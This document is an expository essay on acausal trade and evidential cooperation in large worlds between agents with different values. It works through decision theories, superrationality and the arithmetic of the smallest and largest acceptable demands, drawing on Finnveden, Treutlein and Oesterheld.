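# Bounded and unbounded demands in acausal trade between agents with different values

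## What an acausal trade is and what a demand in it means

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that have no causal contact. Neither can send the other a message or a payment, and neither will find out whether the other did its part. Each still does something the other values, because each takes its own choice as evidence about the other's, or expects the other to have predicted that choice. The usual candidates are civilisations so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Whether a rational agent should take part is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's beliefs and goals. If it should, the next question is how much one side can ask for before the other does better to refuse.

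### Two copies of one program

The case for acausal trade starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), two players who know they reason the same way sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) makes the two players artificial agents with identical source code, which removes any doubt about how alike they are.

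An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best effects. Its choice has no effect on the copy in the other room, and defecting earns it an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does, so it defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had performed. If a program learns that it has cooperated, it also learns that its copy has cooperated, which is worth $1,000,000. Learning that it has defected is worth $1,000, so it cooperates. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the program also cooperates, but for a different reason. It treats its choice as the output of a function that both programs compute. The function must give the same answer in both rooms, so the program chooses the output that would turn out best.

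EDT and FDT differ over which correlations should count. Suppose that smoking does no harm, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the simplest reading of EDT, which many of its defenders reject, an agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute or model anybody's decision. This difference matters for trade because the terms an agent can accept depend on how strongly she thinks she is connected to the other side. FDT is also harder than EDT to apply to agents who are merely similar. According to the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, FDT has no clear formalisation, and it is uncertain how far it extends from exact copies to near-copies.

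Many philosophers side with CDT. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, where a very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box holding $1,000. Under CDT, the agent should take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed one. In a survey of professional philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one. Some variants of CDT recommend cooperating with a copy, but an agent who holds the standard form has no reason to give anything up in an acausal trade.

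### From copies to agents with other goals

Exact copies are an extreme case. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a game for twenty people who can't communicate. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives a simplified version with different payoffs. Each player answers either C (cooperate), which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or D (defect), which adds $5 to her own. If all answer C, each gets $38, and if all answer D, each gets $5. Hofstadter argued that people who know each other to be rational should expect to reach the same answer, and so should answer C. He called this superrationality. When he tried his original game on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated, several of the six for reasons unrelated to his argument.

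The argument doesn't require certainty that everyone will answer alike. In the simplified game, answering C costs a player $5. If her answering C makes each of the nineteen others p percentage points more likely to answer C, her expected gain is $38 × p/100, so C is the better answer when p is above about 13. Modest similarity is enough in this game because answering C benefits the others much more than it costs her.

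Oesterheld extended superrationality from games to agents across a very large universe. If the universe is as large as several theories in cosmology imply, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but have different goals. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can add 1 unit to her own goal or 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art has more art than she can use and could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If the two think alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too, and both benefit. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now better known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

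The example most convenient for arithmetic has two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, anywhere in the universe, and doesn't care about staples. Bob wants as many staples as possible and doesn't care about paperclips. They live in different parts of the universe, and each can spend resources on making either product. They can trade only because each cares about what happens out of reach. If Alice wanted only the paperclips in her own workshop, Bob could do nothing for her.

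### Correlation and prediction

In ECL, Bob's choice depends on Alice's because they face the same kind of problem and reason about it in similar ways. Whatever leads Alice to help will probably lead Bob to help too. Neither needs a detailed model of the other.

The other mechanism is mutual prediction. Bob has a model of Alice, perhaps a copy of her source code that he can run or analyse, and he makes paperclips only if the model shows her making staples. Alice does the same with a model of Bob. In Newcomb's problem, only one side predicts the other; Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. Mutual prediction creates a loop, because Alice must work out what Bob does, which depends on what Alice does. As Oesterheld reports, Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes escape this loop and cooperate.

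Some writers use "acausal trade" only for mutual prediction, and according to the FAQ, ECL is typically not acausal trade in this sense. Oesterheld uses the term more broadly and counts superrationality as a special case, in which what the agents already know implies that their decisions are correlated, so they don't need to model each other. His usage suits a question about the terms of a trade, since the basic arithmetic is the same whether the agents' decisions are linked by similarity or by prediction.

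The terms are set differently, though. A Bob who can simulate Alice can make his paperclips depend on the exact number of staples she would be willing to give in return. In ECL, neither side tells the other a number. Each has to guess which terms the other is likely to settle on, and Treutlein points out that no actual bargaining takes place.

### The terms of a trade, in numbers

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, gives Alice and Bob different costs of production. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. For Bob both cost $6. Suppose that Bob has $60 to spend, which buys 10 staples for himself or 10 paperclips for Alice, and that he will make the paperclips if Alice makes enough staples in return. Suppose also that each thinks cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate. (The prices are Finnveden's; the other figures are round ones for illustration.)

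| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cooperating | What an agent loses, by its own values, when it carries out its side | Bob loses 10 staples |
| Benefit | What the other side gains from that act, by its own values | Alice gains 10 paperclips |
| Demand | What an agent requires the other side to do before it will carry out its own side | The number of staples Bob asks for |
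| Correlation | How many percentage points likelier an agent thinks the other side's cooperation becomes if it cooperates itself | 50 points, for each |
| Leverage | The benefit an agent gives the other side per unit of its own cost | Alice: 6 staples per paperclip. Bob: 1 paperclip per staple |
| Floor | The smallest return at which an agent still expects to gain | Bob: 20 staples |
| Ceiling | The largest demand at which the agent facing it still expects to gain | Alice: 30 staples |

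The floor is 20 staples, where Bob breaks even. He gives up 10 staples for certain, and in return the chance that Alice provides the staples he demands rises by 50 percentage points, so each promised staple is worth half a staple to him. He gains from any demand above 20. Alice breaks even at 30 staples, which is the ceiling. By cooperating she gains half of 10 paperclips in expectation, or 5, and giving up 5 paperclips frees $30, enough to buy 30 staples. A demand of 25, for example, benefits both, because Bob expects 12.5 staples for his 10 and Alice gives up a little over 4 paperclips for an expected 5.

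The correlation in this calculation is a belief, so Alice and Bob may have different figures for it, and no record of past behaviour can show which is right. It also includes each agent's doubt about whether the other exists. In the simplest model in the post *Acausal trade*, agents sit in separate rooms, each able to act only in its own, and each room has an occupant only with some probability. If Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob exists, her correlation can't be above 50 points, however alike they would be.

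### What one side pays and what it receives

It is easy to confuse whether there is a limit to what Alice must give up with whether there is a limit to what she can receive.

If Bob finds a better process, the $60 that would have bought him 10 staples now makes 1,000 paperclips. He still gives up 10 staples, and his floor is still 20. But Alice now expects 500 paperclips from cooperating, so her ceiling rises from 30 staples to 3,000. She receives the same 1,000 paperclips whether she gives 21 staples or 2,999. Receiving more paperclips therefore widens the range of staples she might give, but doesn't determine the number within that range.

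Conversely, a rule that limits what Alice gives does not limit what she can receive. Suppose she gives a fixed 60 staples, which means making 10 fewer paperclips. Bob expects 30 staples from that and will give up almost as many to get them. By giving up that many, he could make nearly 30 paperclips under the old process and nearly 3,000 under the new one. What Alice can receive therefore depends on Bob's leverage, his resources and how much he wants staples.

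The claim to be tested is that Alice can hold Bob's payment to roughly his own cost, so that he gets little more than he needs to make the trade worthwhile, however highly she values the paperclips. Bob gives up 10 staples, but the lowest payment he could accept is 20, because he isn't sure that his cooperating brings hers. Only if the correlation were perfect would 10 be enough. The sensible reading of the claim is therefore that the payment stays near Bob's minimum. An advantage of this reading is that his cost and his return are both in staples, so nobody has to compare the value of paperclips with that of staples.

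The claim doesn't follow from the idea of acausal trade. Both sides gain in expectation whether the price is 21 staples or 2,999. Finnveden notes that the range of acceptable deals can be wide. In a case where both sides count their gains in dollars, he suggests that the most natural deal gives them equal expected gains, which would put the price well above the floor. *Acausal trade* stipulates that a fair deal benefits both sides equally and leaves negotiation out. Treutlein treats the choice as a bargaining problem, in which a good deal depends on the disagreement point, the outcome assumed to follow if there is no trade. That outcome isn't obvious for agents who never meet.

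### Why pay at all?

One objection implies that no agent should give anything in an acausal trade. On this view, Bob has made the paperclips or he hasn't, and Alice's staples won't change that, so she should keep her money and enjoy whatever he has done. Sidney Nagel, who defected in Hofstadter's game, reasoned the same way: "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does."

The objection describes a Bob whose behaviour doesn't depend on Alice's, and with that Bob there is no trade to make. Two copies of one deterministic program give the same output for the same input, so one can't cooperate while the other benefits without cooperating. If the agents are merely alike, the dependence is partial, and the correlation measures it. Alice's ceiling depends on how much her cooperation raises the probability that Bob helps, not on how likely he is to help in the first place. If she estimates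 a 60% chance that he makes the original 10 paperclips when she cooperates and a 10% chance when she doesn't, her ceiling is the 30 staples worked out above. If her estimates are 95% and 90%, he is far more likely to help, but her ceiling is only 3 staples, well under his floor. If both estimates are 90%, she should give him nothing.

A committed causal decision theorist won't accept this, and no experiment will change her mind. As Oesterheld concedes, if Alice does her part of the trade and the paperclips exist, the theorist can always answer that they would have existed anyway.

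Knowledge about the other side can also undo a trade that rests on similarity. Oesterheld imagines a player in a game like Hofstadter's who is about to mail in her choice to cooperate when a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells her that eighteen of the nineteen other players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she no longer has a reason to cooperate. Every other player has heard something similar, which may be why they defect. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before the news arrives. In a trade based on mutual prediction, by contrast, Bob's knowledge of Alice is what ties his act to hers. So before Alice considers any demand, she needs to know what, on her own evidence, connects Bob's paperclips to her staples, and whether that connection still holds given what she has already learned about him.

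## Computing the smallest and largest acceptable demand

When two copies of one program trade, it is clear which act by one corresponds to which act by the other. This isn't clear for Alice and Bob, because she would make staples and he would make paperclips, and nothing about those acts determines how many staples correspond to how many paperclips. Finnveden avoids this problem by counting a way of deciding as an action. Although Alice and Bob do different things, each can make a similar decision to work out a plan that benefits both and then carry out one side of it.

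### A procedure both sides can follow

An agent who follows Finnveden's procedure considers everyone who faces this kind of choice and looks for a joint plan that gives each of them something to do. She must expect the plan to serve her values better than simply pursuing them would, and every other participant must expect the same for their own values, given their own beliefs about how the decisions are connected. Agents working separately should all be able to arrive at the plan. Finnveden suggests that it should leave no gain unclaimed, divide the gains fairly, and either be a natural point to settle on or still work if other agents compute a slightly different plan.

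This description includes nothing about paperclips, staples or Alice's other circumstances, which is the main reason to think the procedure could connect very different agents. The less the procedure depends on one agent's situation, the more plausible it is that Alice's use of it is evidence that others use it too.

The relevant correlation is therefore between two decisions to follow the procedure. Treutlein models partial correlation as uncertainty about how the other side makes decisions. If Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob decides in a way equivalent to hers, so that he cooperates if she does, and a 50% chance that his decision is unrelated to hers, then her correlation is 50 points.

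### Two conditions for a deal

In Finnveden's simplest case with unequal partners, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice at a cost of $1 per dollar sent. Both choose before seeing what the other does, and each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it.

Alice gives up $1 and expects to receive half of whatever the plan requires Bob to send, so she gains only if Bob must send more than $2. Bob expects to receive half of $5, so he gains only if he sends less than $2.50. Any transfer between $2 and $2.50 benefits both. Finnveden suggests $2.33, where each expects to gain about 17 cents.

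The general version needs some symbols. Alice's side of the plan costs her LA and gives Bob GB. Bob's side costs him LB and gives Alice GA. Alice's correlation is cA and Bob's is cB, both written as fractions, so that 50 points is 0.5. Bob can scale his side up or down by any factor k, which changes his cost and Alice's benefit in proportion. Alice gains if

cA × k × GA > LA

and Bob gains if

cB × GB > k × LB.

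Solving each condition for k gives the two limits:

LA / (cA × GA) < k < (cB × GB) / LB

The left-hand side is the floor on what Alice can accept from Bob, and the right-hand side is the ceiling on what she can demand. Some value of k fits between them only if

cA × cB × (GB / LA) × (GA / LB) > 1.

GB / LA is Alice's leverage and GA / LB is Bob's. Finnveden reaches the same inequality by multiplying the two conditions together, which cancels k. A deal that benefits both exists exactly when the product of the two correlations and the two leverages is more than 1. In the dollar example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, so such a deal exists.

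The result would be the same if Alice could scale her side and Bob couldn't, but at least one of them has to be able to. If Bob could send only $3 or nothing, the product would still be 1.25, but he would give up $3 for an expected $2.50.

The inequality also works for agents who want entirely different things, because the units, staples per paperclip and paperclips per staple, cancel out in the product. The product also equals the ceiling divided by the floor, so a product of 1.25 means that the highest acceptable transfer is 1.25 times the lowest.

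### How the range closes as correlation falls

In the dollar example, if Alice and Bob have the same correlation, her floor is $1 divided by that correlation, and his limit is $5 multiplied by it.

| Correlation on each side | Alice needs more than | Bob will pay less than | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | $1.00 | $5.00 | 5.00 |
| 80 points | $1.25 | $4.00 | 3.20 |
| 60 points | $1.67 | $3.00 | 1.80 |
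| 50 points | $2.00 | $2.50 | 1.25 |
| 45 points | $2.22 | $2.25 | 1.01 |
| 40 points | $2.50 | $2.00 | 0.80 |

As the correlation decreases, the smallest acceptable demand rises and the largest falls. They meet at about $2.24, when the correlation is just under 45 points. At lower correlations, any transfer large enough for Alice is too large for Bob.

Finnveden's own version of the paperclip example fails this test. He gives each agent a correlation of only 10 points, so the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1, or 0.06, and no number of staples would suit both. Alice and Bob would each need about 41 points. If each had only 1 point, their leverages would have to multiply to more than 10,000. (He rescues the trade by putting a huge number of agents on each side, which changes the calculation.)

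Much therefore depends on how strongly agents with different values correlate. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. The weaker correlation need not be tiny, since this claim is only about relative size. But if a difference in values weakens the correlation at all, it does so in exactly the trades considered here, where the correlation enters the product twice, once from each side.

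The two sides' correlations can also differ without either agent having made a mistake. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, and each first learns whether that person has paid, except that whoever goes first gets a random answer. All three think alike. Each person's choice is good evidence about the person on their left, whose choice they haven't seen, but poor evidence about the person on their right, whose choice they have probably seen.

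Unequal correlations can shift the price a lot without affecting whether a deal exists. An agent who believes more strongly in the connection is willing to accept worse terms. In the dollar example, if Alice has 90 points and Bob has 25, the product is 1.125 and the acceptable transfers run from $1.11 to $1.25. If Alice has 25 and Bob has 90, the product is the same, but the transfers run from $4.00 to $4.50.

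Investigating the correlation before deciding can therefore be worthwhile. Finnveden considers a symmetrical game in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, which is worthwhile only if the correlation is above 33 points. Each can buy a test, for instance of whether the other decides in a similar way, that will put the correlation at either 50 or 10 points. If the two results are equally likely, the average is 30 points, and an agent who pays without testing expects to lose 10 cents. If both test and pay only when the result is 50, each expects to gain 25 cents, minus the price of the test. Finnveden assumes here that neither agent can observe or predict the other's choice.

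The sharp cut-off in the table comes from the assumption that the giver's loss and the recipient's gain scale in proportion. In Treutlein's model, two kinds of agent can each spend resources on their own goal or the other's, with diminishing returns on each. If Alice has already funded her own goal well, the first unit she diverts from it sets her back little and helps Bob a lot, so her leverage starts high and falls as she gives more. When the benefit grows with the square root of the resources spent, the gains from trade shrink roughly with the square of the probability each kind assigns to any other agent being of the other kind, and disappear only when that probability reaches zero. Under these conditions, weakly connected agents can still make a small trade, even where the linear model would allow none.

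### The most that Alice can receive

Bob's condition for gaining also limits how much Alice can get for what she puts in. The scale factor k has to stay below (cB × GB) / LB, and Alice receives k × GA at a cost of LA. Rearranging Finnveden's inequality in this way gives:

Alice's return per unit of her own cost < Bob's correlation × Alice's leverage × Bob's leverage

In the dollar example, the limit is 0.5 × 5 × 1, or $2.50 for each dollar Alice spends. In the paperclip example with correlations of 50 points, the limit is 0.5 × 6 × 1, so Alice can receive at most three paperclips for each one she gives up. Bob's limit follows the same formula, with Alice's correlation in place of his.

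These figures are what Alice receives if Bob cooperates. How much she can get depends on how confident Bob is that she will cooperate if he does. Her own correlation isn't in the formula, but it determines whether a given return is enough for her.

No correlation can be higher than 1, so even if Alice doesn't know Bob's correlation, she can use the product of their two leverages as an upper limit on her demand. If a trade would give Alice 1,000 units of what she wants for every unit she gives up, the product must be more than 1,000. Otherwise Bob would lose by keeping his side, so she has no reason to expect him to keep it. Because one of the leverages is her own, being bad at producing what Bob wants lowers the limit, and tough negotiating can't raise it.

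### Cost sets a floor and not a cap

The limit on returns can be far above a counterparty's cost, so it doesn't help someone who wants to hold the counterparty to a price near that cost. Suppose Bob can pay $1 to give Alice $1,000,000, Alice can transfer any sum to Bob in return, and each has a correlation of 50 points. Bob's cost is $1, so the lowest price he can accept is $2. Alice expects to gain $500,000 from cooperating, so the most she can accept paying is $500,000, which is 250,000 times Bob's minimum.

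At a price of $2.02, Bob expects to gain a cent and Alice almost $500,000. At $499,999, Bob expects to gain almost $250,000 and Alice $1. Both prices satisfy both conditions. The equal-gain rule that Finnveden finds natural in the smaller example would set the price at $333,334.

Bob's cost affects the calculation only by setting the least he can accept. Helping Alice costs him one dollar, so he would gain from a price of $2.02, but that gives him no reason to ask for so little, just as the fact that Alice would gain from paying $499,999 gives her no reason to pay so much.

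When the correlations are weaker, even the lowest acceptable price is far above cost. If each correlation is 1 point, Bob needs at least $100 for his $1, and Alice will pay up to $10,000. The two limits become equal only when each correlation falls to a tenth of a point, where both are $1,000. If an agent insists on paying roughly what the other side spends, the other side should refuse when correlations are low.

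Treutlein proves a more general result about dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, the agents share beliefs about how their actions are correlated, and each agent's action is the best one for her given what it implies about the others' actions. He shows that any outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every agent as the outcome in which they all simply pursue their own values. In the proof, each agent believes that the others will act to bring about that outcome if she does, and will otherwise pursue their own values.

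Alice and Bob could hold beliefs of this kind about a price of $2.02 or about one of $499,999, and neither would have a reason to depart from that price. Something besides the wish to gain, such as a bargaining rule that both sides find natural, has to determine the price.

### Where the calculation can fail

Finnveden lists several problems with his procedure, which is easiest to argue for when all the agents know each other's beliefs. Agents who will never meet have to guess at these, and then guess what the other side has guessed about them. In the first dollar example, the range is only 50 cents wide. If Alice puts Bob's correlation at 40 points when it is really 50, she will think he won't pay more than $2.00, which is the least she would accept, so she gives up on a trade that would have benefited both. In the million-dollar example, an error of that size would not rule out a deal,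 but the two have far more room to settle on different prices.

Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, accepts the theory but thinks this kind of guesswork defeats the idea in practice. He argues that before any human acts differently because of such a trade, she needs correlated agents whose values differ from hers. She also has to find out what those values are, how common each is among the correlated agents, and what she should do about it. Buhler thinks the existing arguments that people can meet these conditions rest on very questionable premises. Someone who doesn't know what her counterparty wants can't work out her own leverage in Finnveden's inequality, so she can't calculate either limit.

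Another problem is that no human can carry out the procedure exactly. Finnveden asks whether an honest but rough attempt is evidence that more capable agents are following a far more sophisticated version, and whether their following it is evidence about the rough attempts. He leaves this open, along with what to do if more sophisticated agents would change the procedure substantially on reflection. If they would, Alice's correlation with them might be much lower than with agents who reason as crudely as she does.

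A more serious problem for anyone setting a price is that both conditions compare the deal only with no deal. Finnveden points out that agents can also look for another way of cooperating that benefits them more, and that the outcome in which everyone ignores acausal reasons may be the wrong baseline. In the million-dollar trade at a price of $400,000, Alice expects to gain $100,000, so her condition holds. But suppose she could instead follow a procedure that sets the price at $10,000, and she thinks this would make Bob 25 percentage points more likely to help than if she did nothing. That is half the correlation she has at the higher price, but she would expect to gain $240,000. She should therefore turn down the $400,000 price, even though accepting it would leave her better off than no trade.

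Bob can make the same comparison from his side and hold out for a procedure that favours him. How much each can demand then depends on how strongly their decisions correlate under each possible set of terms, whereas the formula uses one correlation figure for each agent whatever the terms. Given that figure, the computed ceiling is still a true upper limit, because Alice does worse above it than with no trade, but she shouldn't necessarily agree to everything below it.

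Treutlein doubts that agents can treat their correlations as settled facts. Alice has to work out what a similar but not identical agent would do in Bob's position, while Bob tries to work out the same thing about her. If she commits herself to refusing any price above $10,000, the commitment may change what she should expect him to do. She is making choices while she estimates the correlation, so she can't finish the estimate first and then use it to decide what to demand.

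The two-agent test can also miss possible trades. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice makes Bob 50 percentage points more likely to make the same choice, but is no evidence about Carol's. In the same way, Bob thinks his choice is evidence only about Carol's, and Carol thinks hers is evidence only about Alice's. In each pair, one of the two correlations is zero, so the product is zero and no two of them can trade. Alice gains nothing by sending $3 to Bob, because that is only evidence that Bob sends $3 to Carol. But she can send $3 to Carol, who believes she has influence over Alice. That is evidence that Bob likewise sends $3 to the person who believes she has influence over him, who is Alice. Alice therefore expects $1.50 in return for her $1, and so do Bob and Carol.

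## Recomputing the limits when each side has many agents

The two-agent test counts only what Alice gives up. But a universe large enough to contain Bob probably also contains many other paperclip makers in Alice's position. Finnveden calls them clippers, and the staple makers in Bob's position staplers. If Alice's decision is evidence about what distant staplers will do, it is also evidence about what distant clippers will do, and every clipper who cooperates makes fewer paperclips.

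### What agents with the same values give up

Suppose there are a million other clippers, and each is 20 percentage points more likely to follow the cooperative procedure if Alice does. If she cooperates, she should expect 200,000 more of them to cooperate too. She values paperclips wherever they exist, so she loses whatever those clippers give up, and her own sacrifice is a tiny part of the total. Likewise, the paperclips Bob makes matter little compared with those made by all the other staplers who become more likely to cooperate. Finnveden therefore leaves Alice's and Bob's own universes out of the calculation.

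This works only for agents who care enough about distant events. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* assumes that a large enough impact outside our light cone (the region a signal from here could ever reach) would matter more to an agent than anything it achieves inside that region.

If Bob is the only other agent, Alice makes a certain sacrifice for a higher chance that he helps, so when their choices are weakly correlated she gives up a lot relative to the help she can expect. When each side has many agents, most of the sacrifice on Alice's side would come from other clippers, and her cooperating only makes their sacrifices more likely. If all the correlations are weak, her cooperating is therefore evidence of only a little extra help from staplers and a little extra sacrifice by other clippers.

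### The many-agent condition

Let nA be the number of clippers and nB the number of staplers. As before, when one clipper does its side of the plan, clippers lose LA and staplers gain GB. When one stapler does its side, staplers lose LB and clippers gain GA, and staplers can scale their side by a factor k. A clipper's correlation is cAB with each stapler and cAA with each other clipper. A stapler's correlation is cBA with each clipper and cBB with each other stapler.

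Clippers gain if

nB × cAB × k × GA > nA × cAA × LA

and staplers gain if

nA × cBA × GB > nB × cBB × k × LB.

Multiplying the two conditions together cancels k and both group sizes, and leaves Finnveden's condition for a deal to exist:

(cAB / cAA) × (cBA / cBB) × (GB / LA) × (GA / LB) > 1

This is the two-agent condition with each correlation between the groups divided by the correlation within a group. It reduces to the two-agent condition if Alice is the only clipper and Bob the only stapler, because each agent is perfectly correlated with itself.

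In Finnveden's paperclip example, the clippers' leverage is 6 and the staplers' is 1. Each agent's correlation is 10 points with members of the other group and 20 points with members of its own, a ratio of 0.5. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so a deal exists. With one agent on each side, the same 10-point correlation gave a product of only 0.06.

If the groups are the same size, then for each paperclip that a clipper gives up to make 6 staples, a stapler has to make more than 2 paperclips and fewer than 3. Suppose there are a million agents on each side and the price is 2.5 paperclips. If Alice cooperates, she expects 100,000 more staplers to cooperate and make 250,000 paperclips, and 200,000 more clippers to cooperate and give up 200,000 paperclips. If Bob cooperates, he expects 600,000 more staples from clippers and 500,000 fewer from staplers.

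Each group in this example needs to get back more than 2 units of its own good for every unit it gives up, and it can't get more than 3. The minimum is the within-group correlation divided by the cross-group correlation. It matters to anyone who hopes to give a counterparty little more than the counterparty gives up. Two lone agents with a correlation of 1 point would each need to get back 100 times what they give up. But if members of large groups have a correlation of 1 point with everybody, whatever their values, each group gains from any return greater than what it gives up. For large groups, weak correlations raise the minimum only if they are weaker across the groups than within them.

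The highest acceptable price is no closer to cost than it was with one agent on each side. In the earlier trade, where Bob pays $1 to give Alice $1,000,000, correlations of 50 points put the acceptable prices between $2 and $500,000. The range would be the same if there were large, equal numbers of Alices and Bobs, and the correlation between the groups were half the correlation within each group.

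Finnveden expects the two correlation ratios to multiply to less than 1 in any reasonable situation, because agents usually correlate most with those who resemble them. One ratio could still be above 1. For example, someone who follows evidential decision theory and believes that many AIs but few humans do the same might think she has more influence over the average AI than over the average human. But those AIs would have the same doubts about humans, so their ratio would be correspondingly low. Finnveden has not worked out what would guarantee that the product is below 1. If he is right that it is, a deal requires the two leverages to multiply to more than 1, so at least one group has to be better at producing what the other wants than at producing what it wants.

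### When one group outnumbers the other

The group sizes cancel out of the condition for a deal, but they still affect the exchange rate. In the paperclip example, k has to lie between 2 × nA / nB and 3 × nA / nB.

Suppose there are 1,000 clippers for every stapler. For each paperclip that a clipper gives up to make 6 staples, each stapler now has to make between 2,000 and 3,000 paperclips, and gives up as many staples to do it. A stapler can accept this because the clippers together make 6,000 staples for every stapler. If there were a million clippers for every stapler, each stapler would have to make 2 to 3 million paperclips. The demand on one member of the smaller group therefore has no fixed limit, but staplers together still make only 2 to 3 paperclips for each one that clippers together give up, whatever the ratio of clippers to staplers. An agent asked to give up thousands of times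 more than any one counterparty therefore can't tell whether the deal is bad by comparing only individual sacrifices.

Staplers may not have the resources for this. If each has the $60 that Bob had earlier, which buys 10 staples or 10 paperclips, none of them can make 2,000 paperclips, so clippers can't give up a whole paperclip each. But if each clipper gives up 0.004 of a paperclip (2.4 cents' worth at $6 a paperclip), the 1,000 clippers make 24 staples for each stapler, who makes 10 paperclips in return. (If nobody can make part of a staple, each clipper can instead give up a whole paperclip with a probability of 0.4%.) The exchange rate is 2,500 paperclips for each one given up, which is within the range. Each stapler spends his whole $60 on the clippers' goal, while a clipper with the same budget spends 0.04% of hers on staples, and both groups still expect to gain.

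Both sides need to know the ratio. Finnveden points out that each agent may reasonably treat its own existence as evidence that its kind is common, so that both groups overestimate their numbers. Suppose the groups are equal in size, but each thinks it outnumbers the other by 25%. Clippers will then want more than 2.5 paperclips for each one they give up, and staplers will make no more than 2.4. A disagreement this small prevents the deal. (A disagreement in the other direction could make an otherwise impossible deal look acceptable to both.)

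The formula also assumes that everyone in a group is in the same position and that all the agents know this. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation would survive a lot of variation and uncertainty, though he thinks fair deals would be harder to find.

### Using beliefs instead of head counts

Alice can't count the clippers and staplers in distant parts of the universe. Treutlein replaces the counts with probabilities. In his model, each agent has a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances, and forms a belief about the type of any other agent. With two types and a very large number of agents, a clipper gains from a compromise if

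p(stapler | clipper) × what she gains when a stapler cooperates > p(clipper | clipper) × what she loses when a clipper cooperates.

Here p(stapler | clipper) is the probability a clipper assigns to another agent being a stapler. Staplers have a matching condition. If clippers are certain that everyone else is a clipper, they have nobody to trade with.

Agents may also doubt that others reason as they do. Treutlein shows that in a simple model this doubt has the same effect as thinking the other type is less common. Suppose Alice thinks clippers and staplers are equally common, but that 20% of clippers and only 10% of staplers make decisions equivalent to hers. Two-thirds of the agents whose decisions match hers are then clippers and one-third are staplers, so she needs each stapler to provide more than twice what each clipper gives up. This is the floor of 2 from Finnveden's example, and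 it would be the same if the figures were 2% and 1%.

The model assumes that the value an agent sees in the universe is a sum of what different agents contribute, which suits someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing but not someone who cares about the average. It also assumes that the agents start from the same prior beliefs. Treutlein warns that without shared priors, the gains could shrink further or the whole analysis could fail. If there are about as many types as agents, hardly anyone shares Alice's values, so she can no longer ignore what she gives up herself.

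### How fast the gains shrink

Treutlein uses the model to calculate how the gains from trade change as agents become less confident that the other type exists in large numbers. He assumes that returns diminish, that the two types have equal resources and equal prior probability, and that the compromise treats them alike. The figures below follow from his formulas and give each agent's gain as a percentage of what it would expect without trade.

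| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.62% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

With square-root returns, halving the belief from 10% to 5% reduces the gain to less than a quarter. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this effect, which Armstrong called a "double decrease". If an agent thinks the other type is rare, it expects help from fewer agents and spends less on helping them. The other type reasons the same way, so the agent also expects less help from each of them. At a belief of 10%, agents spend only about 1.2% of their resources on the other type's goal.

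Logarithmic returns diminish faster. Each doubling of the resources spent on a goal adds the same amount of value, so the first units spent on a neglected goal add a lot. Agents who assign a 10% probability to the other type spend 10% of their resources on its goal. With a billion units, the gains from trade fall roughly in proportion to this probability, and trade stops only when it reaches one in a billion. With 100 units, trade stops at 1%. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretotopia", in which everyone gains far more from trade happening at all than from getting a larger share of the gains. Agents with such values have less reason to hold out for better terms.

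Diminishing returns don't prevent lopsided demands. In another of Treutlein's examples, with square-root returns, three-quarters of all agents belong to one type and everyone knows it. Under his compromise, every agent of either type spends about 85% of its resources on the larger type's goal, which the smaller type doesn't value. This raises the larger type's expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and the smaller type's from 0.25 to about 0.39, so the smaller type's percentage gain is more than twice the larger type's.

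### A good that everyone values

Clippers and staplers need an exchange rate because they want different things, but agents who share some values may not need one. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a million people each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill hers with simulations of herself or with something they all value, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. She values simulations of herself 1,000 times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations of themselves hardly at all. Her values are linear in both goods.

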